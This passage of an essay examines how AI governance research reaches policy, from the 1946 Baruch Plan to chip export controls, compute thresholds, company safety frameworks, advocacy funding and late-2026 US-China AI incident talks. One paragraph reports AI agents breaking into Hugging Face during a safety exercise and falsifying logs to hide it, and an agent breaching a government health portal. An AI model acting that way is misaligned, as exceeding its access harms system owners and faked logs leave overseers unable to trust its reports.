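The most detailed proposal for control came in March 1946. In January, Secretary of State James Byrnes had set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. A group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted the proposal.

The consultants thought inspectors alone could never stop a country from cheating. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium and run every dangerous activity itself, from mining to producing bomb material. Countries could still operate power plants. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories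 in phases.

Part of the plan relied on the hope that nuclear fuel could be "denatured", as Oppenheimer suggested, by mixing in another isotope so that it would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and it has never worked well enough. The report also left open whether the authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the report deliberately avoided the question of whether a great power could veto punishment for a violation.

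The report had an immediate instrumental use. The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, based his own plan on it, but with large changes. His plan would have left mining and refining to private industry and abolished the veto in atomic matters. He also demanded swift and certain punishment for violations, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources as the first step.

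Williams (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary, and it was by the standards of the time. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a plan that reversed its order and put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would remain. The Soviet Union argued that no negotiation could be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to pressure others.

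In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was worthless without Soviet participation, so the abstentions effectively blocked it. According to a government history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, American officials had disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall scheme.

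### Would a better plan have worked?

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe used these negotiations to argue for adaptable, trusted experts. He wrote that Groves almost prevented the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and that Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly.

Much of this is accurate. Groves did oppose appointing the consultants and tried to get a group more to his liking. The historian Alex Wellerstein, cited by Los Alamos National Laboratory, traces the report's philosophy largely to Oppenheimer's beliefs. Baruch changed the plan partly out of vanity, because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He got the job largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, and Truman soon regretted appointing him.

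It is less clear that Baruch's changes mattered. His fight over the veto was probably pointless, as Acheson and others said at the time. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, regardless of the voting rules. The survey of Soviet resources was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both before the United States gave up anything.

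But even a fairer plan would probably have failed. Six months after his essay, Dafoe himself concluded with the historian Waqar Zaidi that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. One cause was a conflict over inspection. The United States needed to see enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a secret bomb project, while Stalin regarded that much foreign access as a threat to his country's survival. If the Soviet Union would not tolerate the least inspection the United States would accept, better drafting could not have produced an agreement.

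Dafoe isn't an independent check on his own argument, but he and Zaidi rely mostly on other historians, several of whom think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Documents from Stalin's own files, presented in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The historian David Holloway discusses these documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

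Zaidi and Dafoe think history would have had to differ a great deal for the result to change. For example, Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the two powers might have had equal forces and fewer quarrels over Europe. They admit that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is less well documented.

This weakens the case for either model of research. The written plan was the best available, and the government adopted much of it. Experts also had access to the government for a while. Oppenheimer taught the committee its physics, and Bush's idea of giving up the bomb in stages appeared in several official proposals and then in Baruch's. None of this produced an agreement. Dafoe is right that nobody could have written the final treaty in 1935, but the episode gives little reason to think that better-prepared experts would have secured a treaty in 1946.

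### Chip research and the rules of October 2022

The link between research and policy is harder to trace for chips, because many of the relevant government papers are still secret. In 2019, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with money from Open Philanthropy. One of its projects mapped the semiconductor supply chain. Between 2019 and 2021, Saif Khan and his colleagues there described how a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominated the market for the most advanced chipmaking machines. They recommended that the three countries jointly restrict exports of those machines to China.

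Several of the people involved then went into government. Matheny took a White House post on technology and national security in 2021. Khan also joined the administration, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had both worked at CSET. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands set their own limits on equipment in 2023.

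The US government was using China's dependence on foreign chip technology before CSET published its main reports, so the research may not have led to the rules. Officials in the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government not to let the company ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and in 2020 they cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. By 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was also arguing publicly that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

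A simple calculation shows how little it means that a paper came before a policy. Suppose researchers have written papers in favour of 80 per cent of the options a government might plausibly choose. If the government never reads any of them, 80 per cent of its policies will still have a paper that came first. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that research caused a given policy, and then finds an earlier paper recommending it, should raise that estimate only to

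0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

An unusual shared detail is much better evidence. If a policy that owed nothing to the paper would contain the same detail only 5 per cent of the time, and one based on the paper certainly would, the estimate rises to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

The chip rules fall between these two results. Coordinating limits on chipmaking machines with Japan and the Netherlands is a fairly specific idea, but anyone who looked up where the machines came from would have thought of those two countries, so the match isn't very surprising. The rules also covered AI chips, while Khan's recommendations had concentrated on the machines.

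The movement of staff is stronger evidence, because it shows how the research could have reached the people drafting the rules. Without CSET, the administration would probably still have restricted chip technology, but perhaps later or with less knowledge of which machines mattered. Hastening or better informing the controls would be valuable if they do more good than harm, which people still dispute.

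This case doesn't clearly favour the product model over the field-building model. Khan became an expert on the supply chain by writing about it, and the government then had the reports and hired their author. A funder who had paid for the reports and counted only their effects would have missed most of the result, but without the reports there might have been no expert to hire.

The controls have also changed since 2022. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed just within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules in 2023. The second Trump administration then moved toward looser controls. In May 2025 it withdrew a planned worldwide system of chip limits, and in December the president said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing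 such sales case by case, but it kept its restrictions on Nvidia's newest chips and on advanced chipmaking equipment. So the policy that looks like the greatest success of compute research remains in force, but in a weaker form.

### The number that outlived its law

Researchers had also proposed using training compute, the processing power used to train a model, to decide which AI models governments should watch. Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can test the model yet. Muehlhauser's policy ideas of April 2023, which included licences for the most advanced models, were part of a wider discussion that year about how to define such models.

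In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

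It is unclear whether the research led to either threshold. Officials who wanted to cover only the largest models had few other numbers to choose from, so they might have arrived at training compute on their own. The public record shows that the idea was circulating before the order, but not which paper, if any, persuaded the White House.

President Trump revoked the executive order containing the US threshold on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The European threshold is still law, and the duties attached to it have applied to developers since August 2025. We can infer little about the quality of the research from this difference, since both governments used the same basic idea. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order alone, but repealing an EU law takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

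Even in the United States, the number stayed in use after the order ended. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because the match is exact, the drafters probably borrowed the number, though as much from an earlier official text and bill as from research. Once a number has appeared in one law, the next drafter can reuse it without having to justify it. Legislators may go on copying a bad number, so it is worth getting such numbers right the first time.

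### From a company promise to a state law

The best documented influence is on the safety policies of AI companies. In 2023 the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company would decide in advance which dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model came close to having one, the company would have to put specified protections in place before going further, and pause if it couldn't do so in time.

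Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for helping to develop it. ARC Evals published its own general account of the idea a week later. The researchers and the company had worked on it together, so this was hardly a case of a company adopting research written in advance. OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

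Companies would probably have published some kind of safety policy without ARC Evals. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish what they were doing about safety. But those policies might have been only lists of good intentions. ARC Evals deserves much of the credit for linking test results to required responses, because that idea is so specific.

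At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties under the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to writing a safety framework and keeping it up to date.

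California's AI bill SB 53 became law only after a more ambitious one had failed. In 2024, the legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them if they caused such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

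The expert report is a rare case of clear instrumental use. The governor asked for advice, received it within months and signed a law that followed much of it, and his office publicly linked the law to the report. The report was written for a decision he already faced, which is much easier than writing for one that may never come. Without it, Wiener would probably still have tried again with a milder bill, but the governor would have had less reason to sign it.

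SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is broadly similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In little more than two years, an idea that one company had adopted voluntarily became law in two American states.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the strictest part of the idea, the promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Later that year, calls to slow down AI development became common even among the heads of AI companies, but a company gives up much less by calling for the whole industry to slow down than by promising to stop alone.

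The new state laws couldn't have prevented this. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and explain important changes to it, but lets the developer decide whether to include a pause, the most burdensome commitment. This division is what one would expect from Dafoe's account of competition, since a rival can take advantage of a pause but gains nothing when another company publishes a document.

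### How long written work lasts

The time between adoption and reversal was often short.

| Policy | Adopted or proposed | What happened to it | Who could reverse or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Blocked after six and a half months | The Soviet Union |
| US controls on AI chips | October 2022 | Tightened in 2023, partly relaxed from 2025 | The current administration |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | Dropped after 29 months | The company |
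| US reporting threshold | October 2023 | Revoked after less than 15 months | A new president |
| EU compute threshold | August 2024 | Still in force | EU lawmakers; the Commission can adjust the number |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it |

Six policies are too few to support statistical conclusions, and the recent ones have had little time to fail. Still, the policies that weakened or disappeared are the ones that one person or company could undo. A researcher who wants her work to last might therefore do better helping with a modest statute than with an ambitious executive order. But a mistaken statute is also harder to correct, and statutes take longer to pass, which matters if AI timelines are short.

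Ideas lasted longer than the policies based on them. The 10²⁶ figure outlasted the order that introduced it, and the requirement to publish a safety framework outlasted Anthropic's promise to pause. Bush's stages passed from one atomic proposal to the next within a year, although his own plan was soon out of date. This looks more like Weiss's conceptual use than the product model. But the ideas that survived were first part of concrete proposals, which gave later drafters something to copy, as a vague call for responsible AI would not have.

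All of these cases are unusual in that somebody noticed them. Nobody keeps a list of the AI governance papers that no official ever read, and those papers may outnumber the successes by a hundred to one. Someone who studies only the successes could learn a lot about how proposals succeed, but not how rarely they do. The recorded failures, such as Bohr's appeal and SB 1047, are unusual too, because they had famous authors or powerful supporters. Ordinary failed proposals leave fewer records, so even researchers who look for failures will tend to find the prominent ones.

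### Who carried the work

In every case where research clearly informed a decision, identifiable people brought it to the decision-makers. Oppenheimer explained the physics to a committee that knew almost nothing about it. ARC Evals worked directly with Anthropic, and Wiener introduced a second bill after the first failed. The influence of CSET's supply-chain reports is plausible largely because some of CSET's staff joined the government. None of the successful proposals seems to have been discovered years later by a stranger who happened to read it. Wells's novel comes closest, though it influenced a physicist at a time when it could not yet have influenced a government.

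This doesn't show that people would have succeeded without the written work. Oppenheimer's committee was persuasive because it had a detailed plan, and a state senator needs the text of a bill before anyone can vote on it. Written work can also fail when the person who wrote it lacks influence. When Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman dismissed him as a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policymaking afterwards. A few months later Oppenheimer wrote the best plan available, but Baruch decided what to do with it.

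## Whether people and advocacy matter more than written research

If research reaches decisions mainly through people, a field might do better to train more people, or send more of them to talk to politicians, than to write more papers. Dafoe's guess that about 80 per cent of the value of research lies outside the written product also suggests this. Many figures about people are available, but most come from the organisations that train or fund them.

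### How many people there are

In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of CeSIA cites McAleese's 2025 count of about 500 people working on the non-technical side of AI safety, at roughly 45 organisations. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 100.

The total is rough. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at a Cambridge research centre where one staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work concerned advanced AI. It leaves out RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the policy staff of every leading AI company except OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also excludes a separate profession that is also called AI governance. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) describes the teams that companies set up to manage their own use of AI, often under managers who used to work on privacy.

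### What the fellowships report

The best-known route into the US government is the Horizon Fellowship, which trains technical experts and places them in Congress, the White House, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is placing another 35 in 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. It claims a 100 per cent placement rate, which may be true almost by definition, since the fellowship is a placement. A more useful figure is that over 90 per cent of alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's advertisement for students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

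Other programmes report less. ML4Good, which runs short training courses in technical AI safety, has about 400 alumni, and its founder says about 150 of them now work in the field. Some of them are at the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Comparable percentages are hard to find for GovAI or the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. GovAI names some of the places its alumni have gone, but a few impressive jobs are hard to interpret without knowing what the other alumni did.

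Coefficient Giving asked several hundred people in AI safety what led them into the field. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, over 60 per cent named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors. But the survey only covered people who had joined the field, so it left out those who took part in the same projects and then did something else. Coefficient Giving also funds many of these projects.

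### Would they have gone anyway?

People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so many would probably have found another way in. The best evidence on how many comes from outside AI. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting your foot in the door*, followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public service fellowships for up to 19 years. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but never became fellows. The study estimates

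effect = change in government employment among fellows − change among finalists

The fellowship made fellows 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after it. The effect shrank but lasted at least eight years from the start of the programme. Yet 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards.

If Horizon had 80 alumni and the same effect, about 72 would be in policy or government, but only about 24 of them because of the fellowship. That is still a large effect for one programme. The real number could be higher or lower, because AI specialists have better-paid alternatives than most applicants, and Horizon counts think tanks as well as government.

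Subtracting the earlier figures removes any constant difference between fellows and finalists. But the selectors may have picked people whose careers were about to advance faster anyway, and the subtraction would not correct for that.

A fairer comparison would use applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If a programme scores everyone out of 100 and admits those with at least 80, the people who scored 79 and 81 are probably much alike. An evaluator could follow both groups for five years, including those who stop responding, and compare their jobs.

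The difficulty is sample size. With 20 people in each group and about half of them in government, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points, too wide to reliably detect even an effect as large as the one Linos and colleagues found. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 190 people in each group. To reach that number, several programmes would have to share their data, or decide between the closest candidates by lottery and wait some years.

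### From a job to a better decision

Even a perfect study of careers would not show whether people improved decisions about AI, which is what the field cares about most. Suppose a quarter of the 24 extra people in the example each work on an important decision about AI and have a 10 per cent chance of improving it. The expected result is 0.6 better decisions, or fewer if some of these people took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have had.

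An evaluator could learn more by giving both groups the same draft bill with a serious mistake in it and seeing who finds the mistake. The evaluator could also compare congressional offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one, to see whether the offices with fellows asked better questions at hearings or fixed more errors in bills. Someone would have to judge what counts as better without knowing which offices had fellows.

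The people who favour training therefore rely mostly on experience. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues that building the field's capacity has been extremely valuable and that too few people do it. One reader went further and claimed that very little of people's impact in AI safety comes from their research. Another, who expected AI systems to match top experts by about 2028, would already put less effort into recruiting beginners because they might not be ready in time. None of this measures Dafoe's 80 per cent, though the fellowship study is some evidence that training has an effect.

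### Too many researchers for each advocate?

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025 after most of the field's main donors declined to fund it. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he argues that the field spends too much on research and too little on persuading politicians.

He had counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He based the count on websites and LinkedIn profiles, and left out government employees and people who only recruit or raise funds. He also left out his own staff of ten, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Including them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He didn't publish the names, because many organisations prefer to avoid publicity, but he offered to consider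 sharing the list with people who had a good reason.

Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors, who are very useful when one serves a thousand builders but can't do much when five serve a single builder. He also found that politicians often lacked basic knowledge. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear from him that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI developers, which he could tell them without any new research.

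A simple model shows what his argument depends on. If R is the number of researchers, A is the number of advocates, and the field's results are proportional to

Rᵇ × Aᶜ

then the best ratio of researchers to advocates is b ÷ c. A ratio of 3.6 is right only if 1 per cent more research adds 3.6 times as much as 1 per cent more advocacy. That seems unlikely if research is useful only through the advocates. But company staff and officials also read research, and a paper written in Washington can help an advocate in Ottawa, so the 55.75 advocates aren't its only users.

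The head of CeSIA would like at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. His essay describes how one employee of the campaign group ControlAI organised Canadian members of parliament from several parties and prompted hearings on superintelligence. It also reports that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, a number that has doubled about every five and a half months.

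It isn't clear how much of that growth is due to advocates, since AI was also becoming much more capable. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic's Mythos model and the White House meeting that followed may have raised politicians' awareness of cyber risks more than all the civil society groups combined. Persuasion is also slow. The essay cites an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that politicians need to hear the same message many times from different people, which is a reason to hire more advocates but also makes changing each mind expensive.

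### When advocates ask for the wrong thing

More advocacy is only good if the advocates ask for something that helps. By the formula used earlier for a programme that trains experts, A advocates who are each right with probability r are worth

A × (2r − 1)

At r = 0.55, a hundred advocates are worth 10. Research that raised r to 0.65 would make them worth 30, as much as hiring two hundred more at r = 0.55. At r = 0.9, the same improvement of 0.1 would raise their value by only a quarter. Whether the field needs researchers or advocates therefore depends heavily on how sure people in it already are about what to ask for.

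Green-Lowe is quite sure that developers of billion-dollar models should have to consult someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing them. He estimates that even a strict system would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He values each life at $1 million, so a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a billion lives is worth $1 trillion. On his figures, the rules would justify a year's cost if they had even about a one in a million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people. His calculation leaves out the chance that a badly designed rule causes such a disaster, though he argues at length that modest rules wouldn't drive companies abroad or create a monopoly.

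Advocacy can also backfire even when the policy is good. One reader replied that advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, and that Republicans turned against fairly neutral ideas just because the administration adopted some of them. Green-Lowe partly agreed, saying that advocates should have insisted on support from both parties and that the executive order on AI was too weak to be worth the hostility. Richard Ngo also objects that people who hear about a danger without a concrete proposal may respond by joining the AI race, as OpenAI's founders did.

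Advocates may also lose their credibility as experts. The head of CeSIA finds this concern persuasive because technical and diplomatic meetings are often closed to groups that only campaign. He thinks separate organisations should handle advocacy and expert work. That seems right, and it means advocates need someone independent to check their claims.

His own essay is an example. It reported that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI used the word "takeover", and that fewer than 1 per cent mentioned existential risk. A reader went through the submissions with an AI model and found that 108 of them, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. The author kept the narrower claim about existential risk but added the correction. A minister who found those 108 submissions before the correction might have stopped listening to him.

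### The costs of working through people

An adviser's funder and employer may want different things. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to licensing rules that could protect leading companies with ties to the funder. Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a different group of congressional AI fellows.

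Horizon's supporters saw the same arrangement as a public service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's head, presented it as a way to help lawmakers who couldn't keep up with the technology. Both views can be true, because an office with no AI specialist gains a lot from having one, and a funder can influence policy by choosing whom to train, even if it never tells fellows what to do. Offices and the public should at least know who funds the fellows.

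The scrutiny didn't stop Horizon, which has more than doubled the size of its groups since it began. But much of the field is still cautious about saying what it believes. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission by about ten organisations that didn't name any specific risk, though most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. CeSIA refused to sign the submission, but had taken the page about risks off its own website, which he now regrets. If a group hides its main concern and a journalist finds out, officials have good reason to distrust its other advice.

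Private advice is also hard for outsiders to assess. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), the head of CeSIA says that about 70 per cent of its work consists of private communication, such as memos and letters to a single policymaker. He can point to some results, including questions about whistleblower protection in an international reporting scheme for AI companies. A critic who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused several of the larger outcomes for which it claimed partial credit. He added that nobody corrects bad advice given in private, and that an adviser who wants to stay welcome may avoid awkward subjects. If only three or four officials matter, one clumsy group can damage their trust in everyone else. Mistakes in a published paper can also embarrass its author, but other people can find them.

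### A small circle of funders

The same few people often decide which researchers, trainers and advocates get paid. In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving says most of the available money is held up because so few grantmakers can find and check projects. It expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million, and plausibly more than $100 million, to dozens or hundreds of people in the first year.

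Coefficient Giving funds groups that disagree with one another, as its grants on AI and biological weapons show. But if a handful of grantmakers consider someone's ideas unpromising, that person may have nowhere else to apply, and researchers who know this may choose topics that are more likely to be funded. Green-Lowe thinks donors hold advocacy to an unreasonably high standard. His group's closure doesn't prove this, since the group had also made hiring mistakes and the donors may have had good reasons they didn't publish.

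More grantmakers would help with the backlog, though they would add less variety if they all came from the same circle. A funder could also let people outside that circle distribute part of its money, and accept that it will dislike some of their choices.

### A permanent institute modelled on RAND

The economist Scott Wallsten wants researchers to be fully independent of their funder. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he proposes an institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. A donor would give it an endowment and could never take the money back. The scholars would choose their own questions and work away from political capitals.

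His diagnosis is nearly the opposite of CeSIA's. He thinks a lack of basic concepts is a deeper problem than a lack of political will. For example, different communities use "AI safety" in at least four senses, so they talk past one another. He compares this to the late 1940s, before researchers at RAND and elsewhere spent about fifteen years developing ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack). The new institute would model competition between developers, test whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them, and establish the facts after accidents. It wouldn't need access to companies' models.

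Wallsten wants a new institution because the existing kinds are fragile or compromised. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, and Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. He thinks bodies that depend on industry money drift towards whatever everyone can accept.

The institute would need an endowment of about $300 million if it spent 4 per cent of it each year. That is less than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. But RAND is an awkward model for an independent institute, because its early money came mainly from the US Air Force, which wanted its answers. Several of its analysts also brought their ideas into the Defense Department when they joined it in 1961. Fourteen scholars far from any capital would need some other way to reach officials. They also couldn't spend fifteen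 years developing the concepts if the main decisions about AI come within five.

Wallsten considers several objections, including that donors could expand existing institutions instead and that AI may not be the kind of problem institutions can solve. An irrevocable endowment is also risky because it protects a weak institute as well as a good one. A donor could begin with a ten-year grant and endow the institute later if its work proved useful, but the scholars would then know throughout those ten years that they had to please the donor.

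## Whether it is time to move from preparing to drafting plans

Wallsten's fourteen scholars would develop concepts for years before anyone turned them into rules. Dafoe also puts preparation first, but in 2020 he thought written solutions become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer, more urgent and more in need of a text. His extreme example is the constitution of an important new institution, which somebody has to write. Even there, he expected the drafters to rely heavily on knowledge they had never written down.

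His exception suggests three tests. A problem is in focus if two competent people, drafting separately, would at least be answering the same question. It is urgent if the decision will probably be made before someone who waited to be asked could finish a draft. There is demand if a researcher can name an official or a company that needs the text and has the power to adopt it. International control of AI, Dafoe's main example, probably failed all three tests in 2020, but some narrower problems passed them by early December 2026.

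### What people needed in writing in late 2026

The open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026 created little work for drafters, because it could be answered without writing any rules. That summer's accidents gave drafters more to do. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

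In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, that the industry should coordinate its pace, and that governments should cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Someone has to write the terms of the evaluators' work, including which models and records they may see, what they may publish, and whether the company can dismiss them.

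On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". Even under a voluntary accord, an auditor needs a standard to check a company against.

The talks between the United States and China produced the most specific demand. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would resume by November, according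 to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two governments used different names for what they had agreed on. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The US promised a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, for all AI. The Chinese statement uses "AI incidents". Neither term makes clear when an official should use the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

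Several experts told VOA what the missing rules would have to cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably to employ technical staff to handle this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the rules to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

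Bessent, the US treasury secretary, widened the agenda in November. He said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri went further in a Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

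The next round was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account said only that AI should stay under human control and named no military limits. The article also asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

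### Did researchers have the texts ready?

The table gives a rough judgement for four of these problems.

| Text | In focus? | Urgent? | Who could adopt it? | What existed already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the incident channel | Yes, though the threshold is open | Yes | The two governments | Reporting duties in state laws; designs for crisis communications |
| Terms for auditors and embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | The companies | Published safety frameworks; proposals for outside risk assessment |
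| Meaning of human control over military AI | Only partly | Possibly | The two governments | The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons; few concrete scenarios |
| Verified limit on AI training | Yes | Only on short timelines | Nobody obvious yet | A full draft treaty; several studies of verification |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most complete text in the table, but it is also the only one with no obvious user. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Some politicians want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. If her side gained power, verification methods could quickly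 be put to use, but in December 2026 her side lacked the power to decide the matter.

Researchers had useful parts for the incident channel but apparently no complete text that both governments could adopt. California's SB 53 already makes the largest developers report serious incidents, so a drafter could start from its definitions, although those reports go to the state. As the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) responded to the planned line in *Before the first AI crisis*. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system that would prevent conflicts or stop them from escalating. CATALINK helps with how the two governments would communicate, but it doesn't settle which systems an AI agent would have to break into before they contacted each other.

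Researchers could also adapt Mengesha's proposed registry, in which organisations state in advance what would make them act, for this purpose. They could take twenty possible incidents, such as an American AI agent entering a Chinese hospital's network, and ask officials from both countries which ones they would want to hear about. Their disagreements would show where to set the threshold.

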